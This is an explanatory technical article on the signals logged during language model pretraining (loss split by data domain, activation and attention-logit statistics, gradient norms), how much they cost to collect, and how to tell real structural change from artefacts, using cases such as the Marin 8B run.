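# Signals Logged During Language Model Pretraining: Losses by Domain, Activation Statistics and What They Reveal

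## What is recorded during a training run, and what counts as structural change?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of its learning happens during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A training program runs trillions of words through the network and repeatedly adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. As it runs, the program automatically logs measurements, called telemetry. Nearly every team logs the loss, which measures prediction error. A program can also log the size of the values inside the network, how narrowly its attention focuses on single words, and the size of each weight change, among other things.

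Engineers read these logs to catch internal faults early, because a large run takes months and few teams can afford to repeat one. Researchers read them to find out when a network acquires a new ability. Both tasks are difficult because the recorded values change constantly, and much of that change has nothing to do with how the network works.

### Loss, steps and the learning rate

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network gives every item in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability $p$ that it gave to the token that did come next:

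$$\text{loss} = -\ln p$$

If the network gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 to the three tokens that followed, the losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, with an average of 2.23. The one badly predicted token accounts for more than two thirds of the total loss, which can't be seen from the average alone.

Some authors report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss (here about 9.3). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent, and predicting text and compressing it as the same task. A token predicted with a probability of 0.25 takes two bits to encode, and more probable tokens take fewer, so better predictions make shorter files. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that turns the predictor into an assistant.

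The training program processes text in batches. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is the K2 Team's account of six fully open language models. The largest has about 375 billion weights, and each of its training batches held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 34 million tokens. For each batch, the program computed the loss, then the gradient (how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly), and then updated all the weights once, which is called a step. The run took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens. About every 250 steps the program also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and the team kept roughly one for every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

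The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Many recent runs follow a schedule with a warmup, a plateau and a decay. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the warmup, in which the rate rises linearly from near zero, typically takes 1–5% of steps, and the decay takes the last 10–20%. The plateau fills the rest and often lasts weeks or even months, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). The team that trained the largest K2-Horizon model never decayed the rate during pretraining and instead averaged the last few checkpoints.

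The learning-rate schedule affects the logged signals, so readers need to know it to interpret a log. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, the overall size of the weights nearly stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, reports a sharp drop in loss during the decay and attributes it to a larger share of high-quality text. That may be right, but a falling learning rate usually lowers the loss too, and both changes came in the same stage. Drift in a signal is easier to interpret in the middle of a plateau, when the learning rate is constant.

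### One token's path through the network

Our example is the word "bank" in "the river burst its bank", which we assume is a single token. We use the dimensions of the largest K2-Horizon model because it is a transformer, like most current language models.

The network looks up the token's embedding, a vector of 6,144 numbers, in a table. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that each of the 61 layers adds to. Several signals are computed from the vectors in this stream. The activation norm is the length of the vector that a layer produces. An outlier feature is one of the 6,144 dimensions whose values have grown many times larger than the rest. If the program collects these vectors for many tokens, it can also compute how many directions they effectively use (the effective rank) and how closely their directions align (anisotropy).

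Each layer begins with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. This model has 48 attention heads per layer. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token and a key vector $k_j$ for that token and each earlier one, and scores every pair:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, here 128. The score $s_{ij}$ is the attention logit. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head uses these to mix information from the tokens it has scored. For "bank", a useful head might put most of its weight on "river". The attention entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$, measures how widely the weight is spread. It is zero when all the weight sits on one token, and about 2.08 when eight tokens share it equally.

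A feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. The first three layers have one ordinary block each. In each of the other 58, a small router picks 8 of 192 alternative blocks, called experts, for each token, and one further expert handles every token. A program can log the activation norm of each expert and how evenly the router distributes tokens among them. MaxVio, a common measure of imbalance, is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. A MaxVio of 14 means that the busiest expert receives 15 times the average load.

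After the last layer, the network turns the vector for "bank" into 250,624 output logits, one for each vocabulary item, and another softmax converts these to probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every output logit doesn't change the probabilities. The logits can therefore all drift upwards together without affecting the loss, so teams have to log this drift separately to detect it. Some teams also add a small penalty, the z-loss, to keep the scale of the logits near a fixed level.

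The loss itself can be split by source at this point. *DomainPilot* (2026) labels every token with its source and sums the loss for each source at every step. It does this in fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining, but the arithmetic would be the same in pretraining.

The remaining signals come from the update. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, and programs usually record it before clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. The weight norm is the length of the vector of all weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) lists a common way to relate the two, which is to multiply the learning rate by the gradient norm and divide by the weight norm. For the simplest optimizers, this ratio is the size of the step relative to the weights. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient using averages of past ones, so for them the ratio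 is only a rough guide. The update norm is more reliable because it measures the length of the change actually made.

### Live logs and saved checkpoints

Some of these numbers exist only if the training program records them during the run. Anyone with a saved checkpoint can measure others later by loading it and running text through it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) computes the spread of attention logits, the attention entropy and the spread of output logits from saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, two open model families.

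Checkpoints don't record what happens between them. *K2-Horizon* reports a one-step jump in loss from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, after which training continued unaffected. With one checkpoint every 250 steps, such an event almost certainly appears only in the live log. Rolling back a run can also remove large events from the checkpoint record. At step 84,114 of the first phase, the loss began climbing from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed from step 82,001. The spike did not recur, so the checkpoints leading to the finished model contain no trace of it.

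Live logs can also be coarse. The default settings in AMD's *Monitoring and logging*, a guide to the company's training software, print one line every 100 steps and leave out the weight norm. A one-step jump would then fall between two lines or be averaged out. More frequent and detailed logging takes more time and memory. Teams also may not publish everything they log. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published accounts for leaving out the loss spikes and the late-night debugging of data loaders.

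Checkpoints let researchers measure loss on the same text as the network changes, whereas live training loss comes from a different batch at every step. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) could compare 13 OpenAI models, the oldest of them GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had measured them all on the same held-out sample of the company's own code.

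Checkpoints also allow experiments that would wreck a live run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a model with 30 billion weights, describes a stretch between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens in which the average benchmark score stayed near 61. The team gave checkpoints from that stretch the same short fine-tuning and tested them on a different set of benchmarks. Scores rose across these checkpoints from 65.34 to 66.83. The gain is small and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds, but the result suggests that the network was still improving while the usual benchmark average stayed flat.

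### Why a signal moves

There are four possible causes, and only the first two count as structural change, meaning a lasting change in how the network computes.

A network may learn a new mechanism without a noticeable change in its average loss. For example, a hypothetical model cannot reuse a surname from earlier in a document at step 20,000 but can by step 22,000. Its loss on repeated surnames falls from 4.0 to 1.5, but they make up only 0.4% of the tokens, so the average loss falls by just 0.01, too little to notice on the main curve. Switching off two attention heads brings the old errors back, which suggests that the new ability depends on those heads.

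Alternatively, a fault may be developing. For example, the largest attention logit in one head might double every 5,000 steps. The loss would look healthy for a long time because other heads would compensate. Eventually the head would put all its weight on one token whatever the text, and its attention entropy would stay near zero.

An artefact is a change in a logged signal that involves no change in how the network works. For example, if the data loader reaches a long run of software licences, which repeat the same few sentences, training loss might drop by 0.2 for 300 steps and then recover, while loss on held-out text does not move. Real artefacts can be much bigger. When the K2 Team switched its largest model to a new mixture of data, the average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, and was still 0.98 after another 8 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon*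 warns that losses on two different mixtures are not comparable, so the rise does not show that the model got worse. The same shift can also make an alarm less reliable. The team's monitor restarts a run when ten steps in a row have a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. An ordinary step would be below the lower limit in the first phase but above it in the second, so the thresholds need resetting whenever the data change.

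The last possibility is optimization noise. For example, an unlucky batch might triple the gradient norm for one step, making the weights overshoot and the loss rise by 0.1 before recovering within five steps. Before calling such a change noise, one should check that it had no lasting effect. *MiniLingua* judges its gradient spikes benign because training recovered quickly, which is reasonable, but the spikes could still have caused damage that the training loss doesn't show. *BioMatrix* (2026), which covers two models of biological sequences and text, went further. It used held-out data to compare checkpoints from before and after each prominent loss spike and found no meaningful difference.

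Random variation between runs can apparently affect whether a fault develops. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) includes four runs, on data with 35% noise mixed in, that differed only in their random seed. The loss diverged in two of them and stayed stable in the other two. A divergence counts as a fault because of the state of the network afterwards, whatever triggered it.

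### How to judge a signal

Lead time is the number of steps between a signal's alarm and the visible event. A warning is useful only if the lead time is long enough for someone to act and the event is real, which can be hard to establish, as *No Second Run* shows. In its main run, the load imbalance in layer 15 rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, while the average across layers stayed fairly steady. Benchmark gains shrank over the same interval and had largely flattened afterwards. The imbalance could be read as a warning trillions of tokens ahead, though the report claims only a possible association. However, fine-tuning brought out continued improvement in the same run, over a partly overlapping stretch. If the plateau was partly a limit of the benchmarks, it is unclear what the imbalance was a warning of.

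Hits and false alarms mean little apart from each other, because a rule that raises an alarm at every step never misses. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested a new measure of how complex a logged series is. They trained small transformers on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), set the alarm threshold on one group of runs and applied it to others. The measure gave warning of 22 out of 23 loss spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would produce about 110 false alarms.

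The same experiment shows why a new signal needs to be compared with a simpler one. Karlov and Kravatskiy also tried roughness, which compares the step-to-step jumps in the logarithm of the loss with its overall variation. It caught all 23 spikes at the same false-alarm rate. The elaborate measure does detect something, but for this purpose it has no advantage over roughness, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

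Even a signal that passes these tests may be misleading. In another experiment, Karlov and Kravatskiy froze some layers of a small image classifier and, in separate runs, pruned it by forcing half its weights to zero. Their complexity measure, applied to the weight norm, fell in both cases, but the weight updates concentrated in fewer directions after freezing and spread over more directions after pruning. Telling the two changes apart required measuring the spread of the updates independently of the logged weight norm.

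An intervention is usually stronger evidence if it changes only one thing. An attention logit can grow because the query and key vectors get longer or because their directions become more similar. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* attributes the growth in its runs to length, and compares runs with and without QK-norm, which normalizes those vectors. The fix in *No Second Run* is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. In a trial run, the imbalance in layer 15 had passed 14 by the time training reached 3 trillion tokens. The team then weakened the load-balancing penalty a hundredfold, cut the learning rate by more than four fifths, gave the router a different optimizer and changed the data. At the same point in the main run, the imbalance was about 5. The changes helped, but the report says the comparison cannot isolate which of them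 were responsible.

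## How are the signals measured, and at what cost?

A large run spreads its work over thousands of processors (GPUs), each of which handles only part of the batch or part of the network. Most signals take little computation on one GPU, because training already produces the numbers needed to calculate them. The overhead comes from storing those numbers, combining them across GPUs and, for attention logits, accessing them in the first place.

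### Loss by domain

The training program first needs a label for the source of each text. One label per sequence is enough if every sequence comes from a single source. Many programs pack documents from several sources into one sequence, and then every token needs its own label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, store a domain number alongside each token. At every step, each GPU computes the loss at every position without averaging, then adds up the losses and counts the tokens for each domain. The GPUs combine these totals, and only then does the program divide:

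$$\text{loss}_i = \frac{\sum_g S_{i,g}}{\sum_g N_{i,g}}$$

Here $S_{i,g}$ is the summed loss for domain $i$ on GPU $g$, and $N_{i,g}$ is the number of tokens in that sum. Both are summed across GPUs before dividing, because averaging the per-GPU averages would ignore how many tokens each GPU has. If one GPU has 1,000 code tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 10 with an average of 3.0, averaging the two averages gives 2.0, but the correct figure is 1.02.

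With 20 domains, each GPU contributes only 40 numbers per step. The main difficulty is programming, because standard training code immediately averages the loss over all tokens. Böther, Yao and colleagues (2025) built *Mixtera*, a system that supplies training data by source, but still had to change the training framework's loss code to get a loss for each domain.

The program has to count the tokens that enter the loss because their proportions can differ from the planned data mixture. Li and colleagues exclude some tokens from the loss, including the questions in maths problems and the first 100 tokens after each document break. In a mixture of half maths and half web text, maths supplied only 43.6% of the tokens left in the loss.

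They also smooth each domain's loss by adding 1% of the new value to 99% of the old average. This suits their purpose of adjusting how strongly each domain influences training, but it would hide short events. The one-step jump of 0.18 in the K2-Horizon log would move such an average by 0.0018. A domain missing from a batch keeps its previous value, so a flat stretch may mean that no data from that domain arrived. Logging the token count next to the loss shows when this happens.

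### Sampling error

A batch of 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens contains 34 million tokens, which sounds like enough to measure any loss precisely. However, a source with a 0.5% share supplies only about 41 of those sequences. Assume that the average loss of a sequence varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured loss and the loss on unlimited text from that source, is then

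$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{41}} \approx 0.08$$

A source with a 31% share supplies about 2,540 sequences, which gives a standard error of about 0.01. The small source's curve will look eight times as jagged even if the network learns both sources equally smoothly.

Counting tokens instead of sequences makes the small source look far more reliable than it is. Its 41 sequences hold about 168,000 tokens. If the losses of single tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 (another assumption) and are independent, the standard error comes to 0.006, about 13 times too small. Tokens in one sequence share a subject, an author and a format, so their losses tend to be high or low together. For a sequence of $L$ tokens whose losses have standard deviation $\sigma$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sequence's average loss is

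$$\frac{\sigma^2}{L}\,\bigl[1 + (L-1)\rho\bigr]$$

A correlation of 0.04 between token losses within a sequence is enough to produce the assumed spread of 0.5 between sequences. At that correlation, a sequence of 4,096 tokens provides as much information about the source's loss as 25 independent tokens.

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also count sequences rather than tokens when they analyse noise in weight updates. In their derivation, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sequences, however strongly the tokens within each sequence depend on each other, provided the sequences are independent. If a data loader cuts a long book into 30 sequences and puts them all in one batch of 41, the batch may be equivalent to little more than a dozen independent sequences.

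Averaging over steps reduces noise but delays detection. Detecting a change of 0.05 in the small source's loss at two standard errors would require comparing about 20 steps before the change with 20 steps after it. For the large source, one step on each side would be enough.

### Activations

The layer outputs from a single step of the largest K2-Horizon model would fill about 25 terabytes, at two bytes per number. That is too much to save at every step, so each GPU has to summarize the vectors as it produces them. It computes the length of each token's vector and updates a running count, sum, sum of squares and maximum of these lengths. The mean and standard deviation can be calculated from the count and the two sums. Combining results across GPUs only requires adding the counts and sums and taking the largest maximum.

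Medians and other quantiles don't combine this way, because the median of several GPUs' medians may not be the median of the batch. The program can instead count how many values fall into each of a set of fixed ranges. Those counts can be summed across GPUs to give approximate quantiles.

Averages over many experts or attention heads can hide one that is failing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the StepFun team's report, describes a model whose layers have 288 experts each. If every expert in a layer has an activation norm of 1 and one then climbs to 20, the mean rises only to 1.07, but the ratio of the maximum to the median rises from 1 to 20. If an expert instead dies and its norm falls to zero, the mean drops by about 0.3%, while the ratio of the minimum to the median falls from 1 to 0. StepFun encountered both kinds of failure and recommends watching these ratios. Similarly, K2-Horizon's largest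 model has 2,928 attention heads, so if the largest logit in one head rises from 10 to 100 while the others stay at 10, the average of these maximums rises only to 10.03.

Maxima tend to grow with the number of tokens examined. StepFun quadrupled its batch size over the first 400 billion tokens, which could raise a logged maximum without any change in the network.

Measures of how the vectors spread out cost more. To compute the effective rank, a program collects vectors from many tokens, finds the variance along each independent direction and converts these variances into shares $p_i$ that add up to one. The effective rank is

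$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Finding the directions requires decomposing a large matrix, which took 3.6 seconds on one processor for a full decomposition at size 4,000 in a timing test by Huang and colleagues. K2-Horizon's vectors are longer still and every layer needs its own decomposition, so this measurement is better suited to occasional samples or saved checkpoints. Anisotropy takes much less computation. If the program scales every vector to length 1 and averages them, the squared length of the average vector equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs, including each vector's pairing with itself.

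### Gradients, updates and output logits

Programs that clip gradients already compute the gradient norm. Each GPU sums the squares of the entries in its part of the gradient, and the program adds these totals and takes the square root. Two parts with norms of 3 and 4 therefore give a total norm of 5. The update norm is computed the same way.

Logged gradient norms need careful reading because frameworks define them differently. A GPU often processes its share of the batch in slices, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients. *Training Metric Monitoring and Profiling*, a guide to the MindSpore training framework, describes a "local norm", which is how much each micro-batch changes the norm of the accumulated gradient, not the norm of the micro-batch's own gradient. If the accumulated gradient has norm 3 and the next micro-batch adds a gradient of norm 4 at right angles to it, the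 accumulated norm rises to 5 and the logged value is 2.

The scale of the output logits costs almost nothing extra. If $z_v$ is the output logit for vocabulary item $v$, the loss on a token is

$$\ln \sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

The program must compute the first term, the log-sum-exp, to calculate the loss. Logging the mean and maximum of this term reveals the upward drift that isn't visible in the loss.

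### Attention logits inside fused kernels

Ordinary attention computes a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each head's table has 67 million scores, and the tables for all 48 heads in one K2-Horizon layer take up about 6.4 gigabytes. Most training programs avoid storing these tables by using FlashAttention, a fused kernel (a single GPU program that carries out all the steps of attention).

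As Qiu and Yao explain in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), FlashAttention processes queries and keys in blocks small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory. For each query, it keeps the largest score so far ($m$), a running total of exponentials ($\ell$), and a running output. It discards each block's scores after using them and recomputes them for the gradient.

For example, suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first block, and 4 and 0 in the second. After the first block, $m$ is 2 and $\ell$ is $1 + e^{-1} = 1.368$. The second block raises $m$ to 4, so the kernel multiplies the old total by $e^{-2}$ and adds the new terms, which gives $\ell = 0.185 + 1 + 0.018 = 1.203$. At the end, it stores the log-sum-exp of the scores, $m + \ln \ell = 4.19$, and discards $m$.

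The largest logit therefore exists briefly inside the kernel, and a modified kernel can return it. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) worked out which other statistics the kernel can compute in the same pass. The largest attention weight is $1/\ell$, or 0.83 in this example. Attention entropy needs one more running total, the weighted average of the scores (here 3.59), which the kernel subtracts from the log-sum-exp to get 0.60. Measuring how much attention a token receives from all later tokens takes a second pass over the scores, because a query's final weights aren't available until the kernel has processed every block.

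In tests on a single attention layer, the statistics that take little compute added 1–30% to the running time, and configurations that included the second pass added 16–87%. Attention is only part of a network's computation, so the overhead for a complete forward pass was smaller, at 16% for about 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for 35,000. These figures come from running a trained model and computing the statistics only for the tokens in its answers. Training would need the statistics for every token, but it also spends much of its time computing gradients, which the statistics don't slow down, so the overhead could be higher or lower.

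Recording only the maximum attention logit adds less overhead. MagiAttention's *Support Muon QK-Clip*, the documentation of an attention library for training, reports that this slows the attention kernel by about 1–2.5% for ordinary sequences and 2–3.5% for batches of sequences with varying lengths. The kernel finds the maximum within each group of threads, then across the GPU, then across any GPUs that share a long sequence.

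Even an unmodified attention kernel lets us estimate the largest logit roughly, using the log-sum-exp it stores. The largest of $n$ logits must lie between the log-sum-exp minus $\ln n$ and the log-sum-exp itself. With 8,192 keys, $\ln n$ is about 9, so a stored value of 100 puts the largest logit between 91 and 100. That is precise enough to detect exploding logits, but not to distinguish a largest logit of 5 from one of 10.

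A program can also leave the kernel unchanged and recompute the scores for a sample. Taking 64 queries from one sequence of 8,192 tokens reduces each head's table of scores from 134 megabytes to about 1. Sampling estimates a head's typical entropy well but often misses rare extremes. If very large logits appear in one sequence in 1,000, a sample of eight complete sequences will miss them more than 99% of the time.

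Huang and colleagues consider both kernel changes and recomputation unacceptable in a large run, so they track changes in the query and key weights instead. This requires a copy of the earlier weights but no access to the kernel. A mathematical shortcut cuts the time to analyze a change at size 4,000 from 3.6 seconds to 0.12. However, weight changes can't replace the logits, which also depend on the text. MagiAttention's small overhead also suggests that the objection to modifying kernels is too strong, at least for teams whose framework already includes a suitable kernel.

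### Collecting the measurements

Logging overhead adds up when thousands of GPUs each report many signals. StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash on 4,096 GPUs, which sent nearly 6 million messages per iteration, or roughly 1,500 per GPU. The messages included gradient norms and the distribution of tokens among experts in each micro-batch. Combining them synchronously, with every GPU waiting for the result, would have taken several seconds and roughly doubled the length of an iteration.

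The team built a separate metrics server instead. Each GPU sends its measurements asynchronously and continues training, which reduces the overhead to about 100 milliseconds per iteration. The server holds the messages until every GPU has signalled the end of the iteration, then combines them and writes the results to a database. This works well for monitoring, but the results may arrive after the next step has begun. A signal that has to influence the next step, like the domain losses of Li and colleagues, still needs a synchronous exchange, which is practical because it involves so few numbers.

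Standard frameworks now expose many of these signals, but support varies. MindSpore can log the loss and gradient norms for each micro-batch, the number of tokens sent to each expert and the largest attention logit in each layer. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.qk_clip* documents a function that normally limits attention logits but can also log the maximum without changing the weights. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) describes a kernel that returns the maximum scores and the log-sum-exp on request, but labels it a prototype. MaxText, another training framework, stops with an error if a user requests maximum logits with its FlashAttention kernels on GPUs.

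MindSpore writes these measurements only to text logs, so users must extract the numbers before plotting them. Its attention-logit monitor resets the maximum after every step, even when it doesn't print the value, so a logging interval longer than one step misses any spikes on the steps that aren't logged.

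## What does loss by data domain show, and what distorts it?

A program can compute domain loss on the batches the network is training on, or on held-out text that it never trains on.

Training loss by source is easy to log, but it covers only the sources in the current mixture, and the text behind each curve can change. If a team tightens the filter on its web data halfway through a run, the "web" curve tracks loss on different text from then on. Loss on a source can also fall because the loader repeats the source several times and the network memorizes it.

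Held-out loss takes extra computation, since the program has to run a separate set of texts through the network. Because these texts stay the same, comparisons between checkpoints have much less sampling error. Suppose again that the losses of single sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing one set of 41 sequences with a different set of 41 gives a standard error of about 0.11. If the program scores the same 41 sequences at both checkpoints, and the change in loss varies between sequences by only 0.05, the standard error falls to 0.008. But a fixed test set also has quirks, and scoring more checkpoints doesn't average them out.

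Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, which divides held-out text from 16 sources into 546 English and code domains. Some domains cover only a single Reddit forum or programming language. Evaluations commonly reported one perplexity on one pool of held-out text, as if a model that predicted that text well would predict all other text well.

That assumption can fail badly. Magnusson and colleagues report perplexities of 391,171 and 14 on overlapping academic texts, which correspond to losses of 12.9 and 2.6. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a perplexity of only 50,000, so the higher figure means that the model assigned some tokens extremely small probabilities. The subject matter is similar, so the difference probably comes from formatting. Magnusson and colleagues therefore cover format as well as vocabulary in their guidelines for comparing models,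 and ask for checkpoints from matching points in the learning-rate schedule.

### Bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the network fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, adds up the cost of the whole text instead, counting $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token predicted with probability $p$. Dividing that total by the length of the text in bytes gives bits per byte. For a text of $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

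$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_t = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2}$$

For example, suppose one tokenizer cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens, and a model using it has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token. Another tokenizer cuts the same text into 200 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 2.5. Both models have a total loss of 500 nats, or 721 bits, which is 0.72 bits per byte, even though the second has a higher loss per token. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* makes the same correction in units of perplexity, by adjusting every model's score to one tokenizer's token count. With the first tokenizer as the reference, the second model's perplexity would drop from 12.2 to 7.4, the same as the first model's.

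Within a single run the tokenizer doesn't change, so converting loss per token to loss per byte only multiplies each domain's curve by a constant. The conversion matters when comparing different models, or different domains in one model. It can't correct for differences in format, because stray spaces and markup add bytes that the model has to predict.

### The Marin 8B run

Marin, an open project, published a retrospective on training a model with about 8 billion weights, including the mistakes the team made. The team trained the model on nearly 13 trillion tokens and changed the recipe several times. The first data mixture was 92.6% filtered web text, with a little code, mathematics and science. During training, the team logged held-out loss on much of the Paloma benchmark and paid most attention to the English part of C4, a collection of web pages.

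In the first phase, the team kept the learning rate at its peak for 90% of the steps but regularly interrupted the plateau with a short decay. Loss falls during a decay partly because large steps keep the weights fluctuating around better values, and smaller steps let them settle. Marin divides the loss into a "river", the slow underlying progress, and a "hill", the extra loss from these fluctuations, which a decay removes. At the end of the run, the team held the rate constant at a very low level. The fall in loss then slowed dramatically, as one would expect if the decay had been producing much of it.

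A drop in loss during a decay is therefore poor evidence of new learning. A better test is to start decays of equal length from two checkpoints on the plateau and compare the final losses. Both decays remove the fluctuations, so the remaining difference mostly reflects progress between the two checkpoints.

For the first 200,000 steps, Marin decayed the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000. It then switched to longer, less frequent decays of 2,000 steps in every 20,000. Loss fell on C4, Wikipedia, academic papers and other web text. It rose markedly on Reddit forums, tweets, 4chan and "manosphere" forums, though on most of these it began to fall again after the initial jump.

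A single trailing space at the end of texts caused the pattern in the curves, which could be mistaken for the model forgetting informal English. Texts in some Paloma domains always ended in a space, which the team had not stripped, while the training data had no such spaces. The longer decay made the model more confident about the format of its training data, so it gave the final space a lower probability.

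The length of the texts may help explain why the effect was so visible on social media. Suppose the loss on the final space was 10 bits before the longer decay and 14 bits after it. The 4 extra bits would add 0.04 bits per byte to a 100-byte tweet, but only 0.0004 to a 10,000-byte article. The model could predict every word of the tweet slightly better than before and still score worse on the tweet overall.

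Stripping the spaces and scoring the same checkpoints again can catch this kind of artefact. So can splitting the loss by token, because the increase would be concentrated on the last token of each text. The per-token split can also help to show when a network learns a skill.

#### Averaged weights

In the second phase, Marin also evaluated an exponential moving average of the weights. After each step, the new average was 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights, so it covered roughly the last 200 steps. Averaging cancels some of the fluctuations, as learning rate decay does, but training can continue without lowering the learning rate.

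On C4, the averaged weights scored about 0.015 bits per byte better than the current weights, or about 0.05 in loss per token if a token covers 4.5 bytes. The team was surprised that the gap didn't change as training continued unless the learning rate or the data changed. In a later phase, it was a steady 0.017 bits per byte.

Because the gap was so stable, the averaged curve showed little about learning that the ordinary curve didn't. But the size of the gap matters when comparing checkpoints. A difference of 0.015 is weak evidence of learning if only one of the two scores comes from averaged weights. A missing gap can also reveal a programming error. When the team first implemented the average, they did it the wrong way round, and the early averaged scores barely differed from those of the current weights.

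#### High-quality data and task scores

Before changing the data, Marin tested candidate sources in small experiments. Each ran a short decay on a mostly trained model, using about 70% of the original mixture and 30% of a source usually considered high quality, such as Wikipedia or academic papers. A control run used only the original mixture.

The high-quality data consistently lowered loss on held-out text of the same kind, but task scores got worse. The team attributes this to papers and encyclopedia articles containing few multiple-choice questions and little similar material, both of which are more common on the wider web. Replacing nearly a third of the mixture removed much of the text from which the model learned to follow examples in a prompt.

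A further experiment supports this explanation. When the team used 15% high-quality text and 15% FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, most runs improved in both loss and task scores. A mixture with 30% FLAN and no high-quality source did worse than the control, so FLAN alone was not enough.

These loss curves were accurate, and the model had become better at predicting papers and encyclopedia articles, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a general improvement. When the held-out text comes from the same source as newly added training data, a team also needs to check other domains and some tasks.

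#### The rise in C4 loss

At 3.78 trillion tokens, Marin began its first long learning-rate decay and changed its data mixture. About 68% of the new mixture was web text from a more strictly filtered version of the earlier source, and most of the rest was papers, mathematics, and questions and answers. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the next trillion tokens, which should have lowered the loss, but C4 loss rose sharply.

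Benchmark scores gave no sign of serious damage. The model scored 65.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly ahead of two comparable open models. The team suspected that the new web data differed more from C4 in formatting than the old data had, but did not investigate.

Later C4 losses make a data effect more likely, but they don't show whether format, topic or filtering was responsible. After that decay, the team raised the learning rate again and switched to Nemotron-CC, another web collection. C4 loss settled well below its level on the earlier plateau, although the learning rate was the same. It also fell a lot in the final decay, when Nemotron-CC made up 70% of the mixture. But the model had seen trillions more tokens by then, and the final decay also used larger batches, a lower final learning rate and a z-loss.

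Format can affect these scores. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares ways to turn web pages into text and reports that preserving some of the formatting lowered loss on Paloma. A direct test of the C4 explanation would prepare the same documents in both formats and score the checkpoints from before and after the change on each version. If formatting caused the rise, the loss should increase in only one of the formats.

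In a side experiment with a deeper decay, the training loss rose slowly, and this rise was not an artefact but the result of a fault in the output layer.

### When the mixture changes

Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, describes a model that grew in four stages, from 2 billion weights to 5, 9 and finally 120 billion. Each stage started from the trained weights of the one before. The planned share of web text fell at every stage, while code and STEM (science and mathematics) took up more of each batch. Shravan gives these held-out losses for the first three stages:

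| Domain | Loss at 2B | Loss at 5B | Loss at 9B | Planned share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.07 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 13%, 25%, 33% |
| STEM | 2.35 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 7%, 17%, 32% |
| Web | above 4.1 | above 4.1 | above 4.1 | 72%, 50%, 27% |

Shravan credits the code result to a rule that reserved part of every batch for code, reasoning and Indian-language text. The model evidently learned to predict code better, but the rule's effect can't be isolated because there was no run without it, and model size, training time and the total share of code also increased.

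Tokenization also explains part of the gap in loss between code and web text. In the training data, a token covers about 3.5 characters of code but about 4.5 characters of web text. In bits per character, the 9B model's loss is about 0.64 on code and at least 1.3 on web text, so the ratio is about 2.1, down from about 2.7 per token. Code is also highly repetitive, with the same imports and licence headers in many files, so a lower loss on code doesn't mean that the model is better at programming than at writing.

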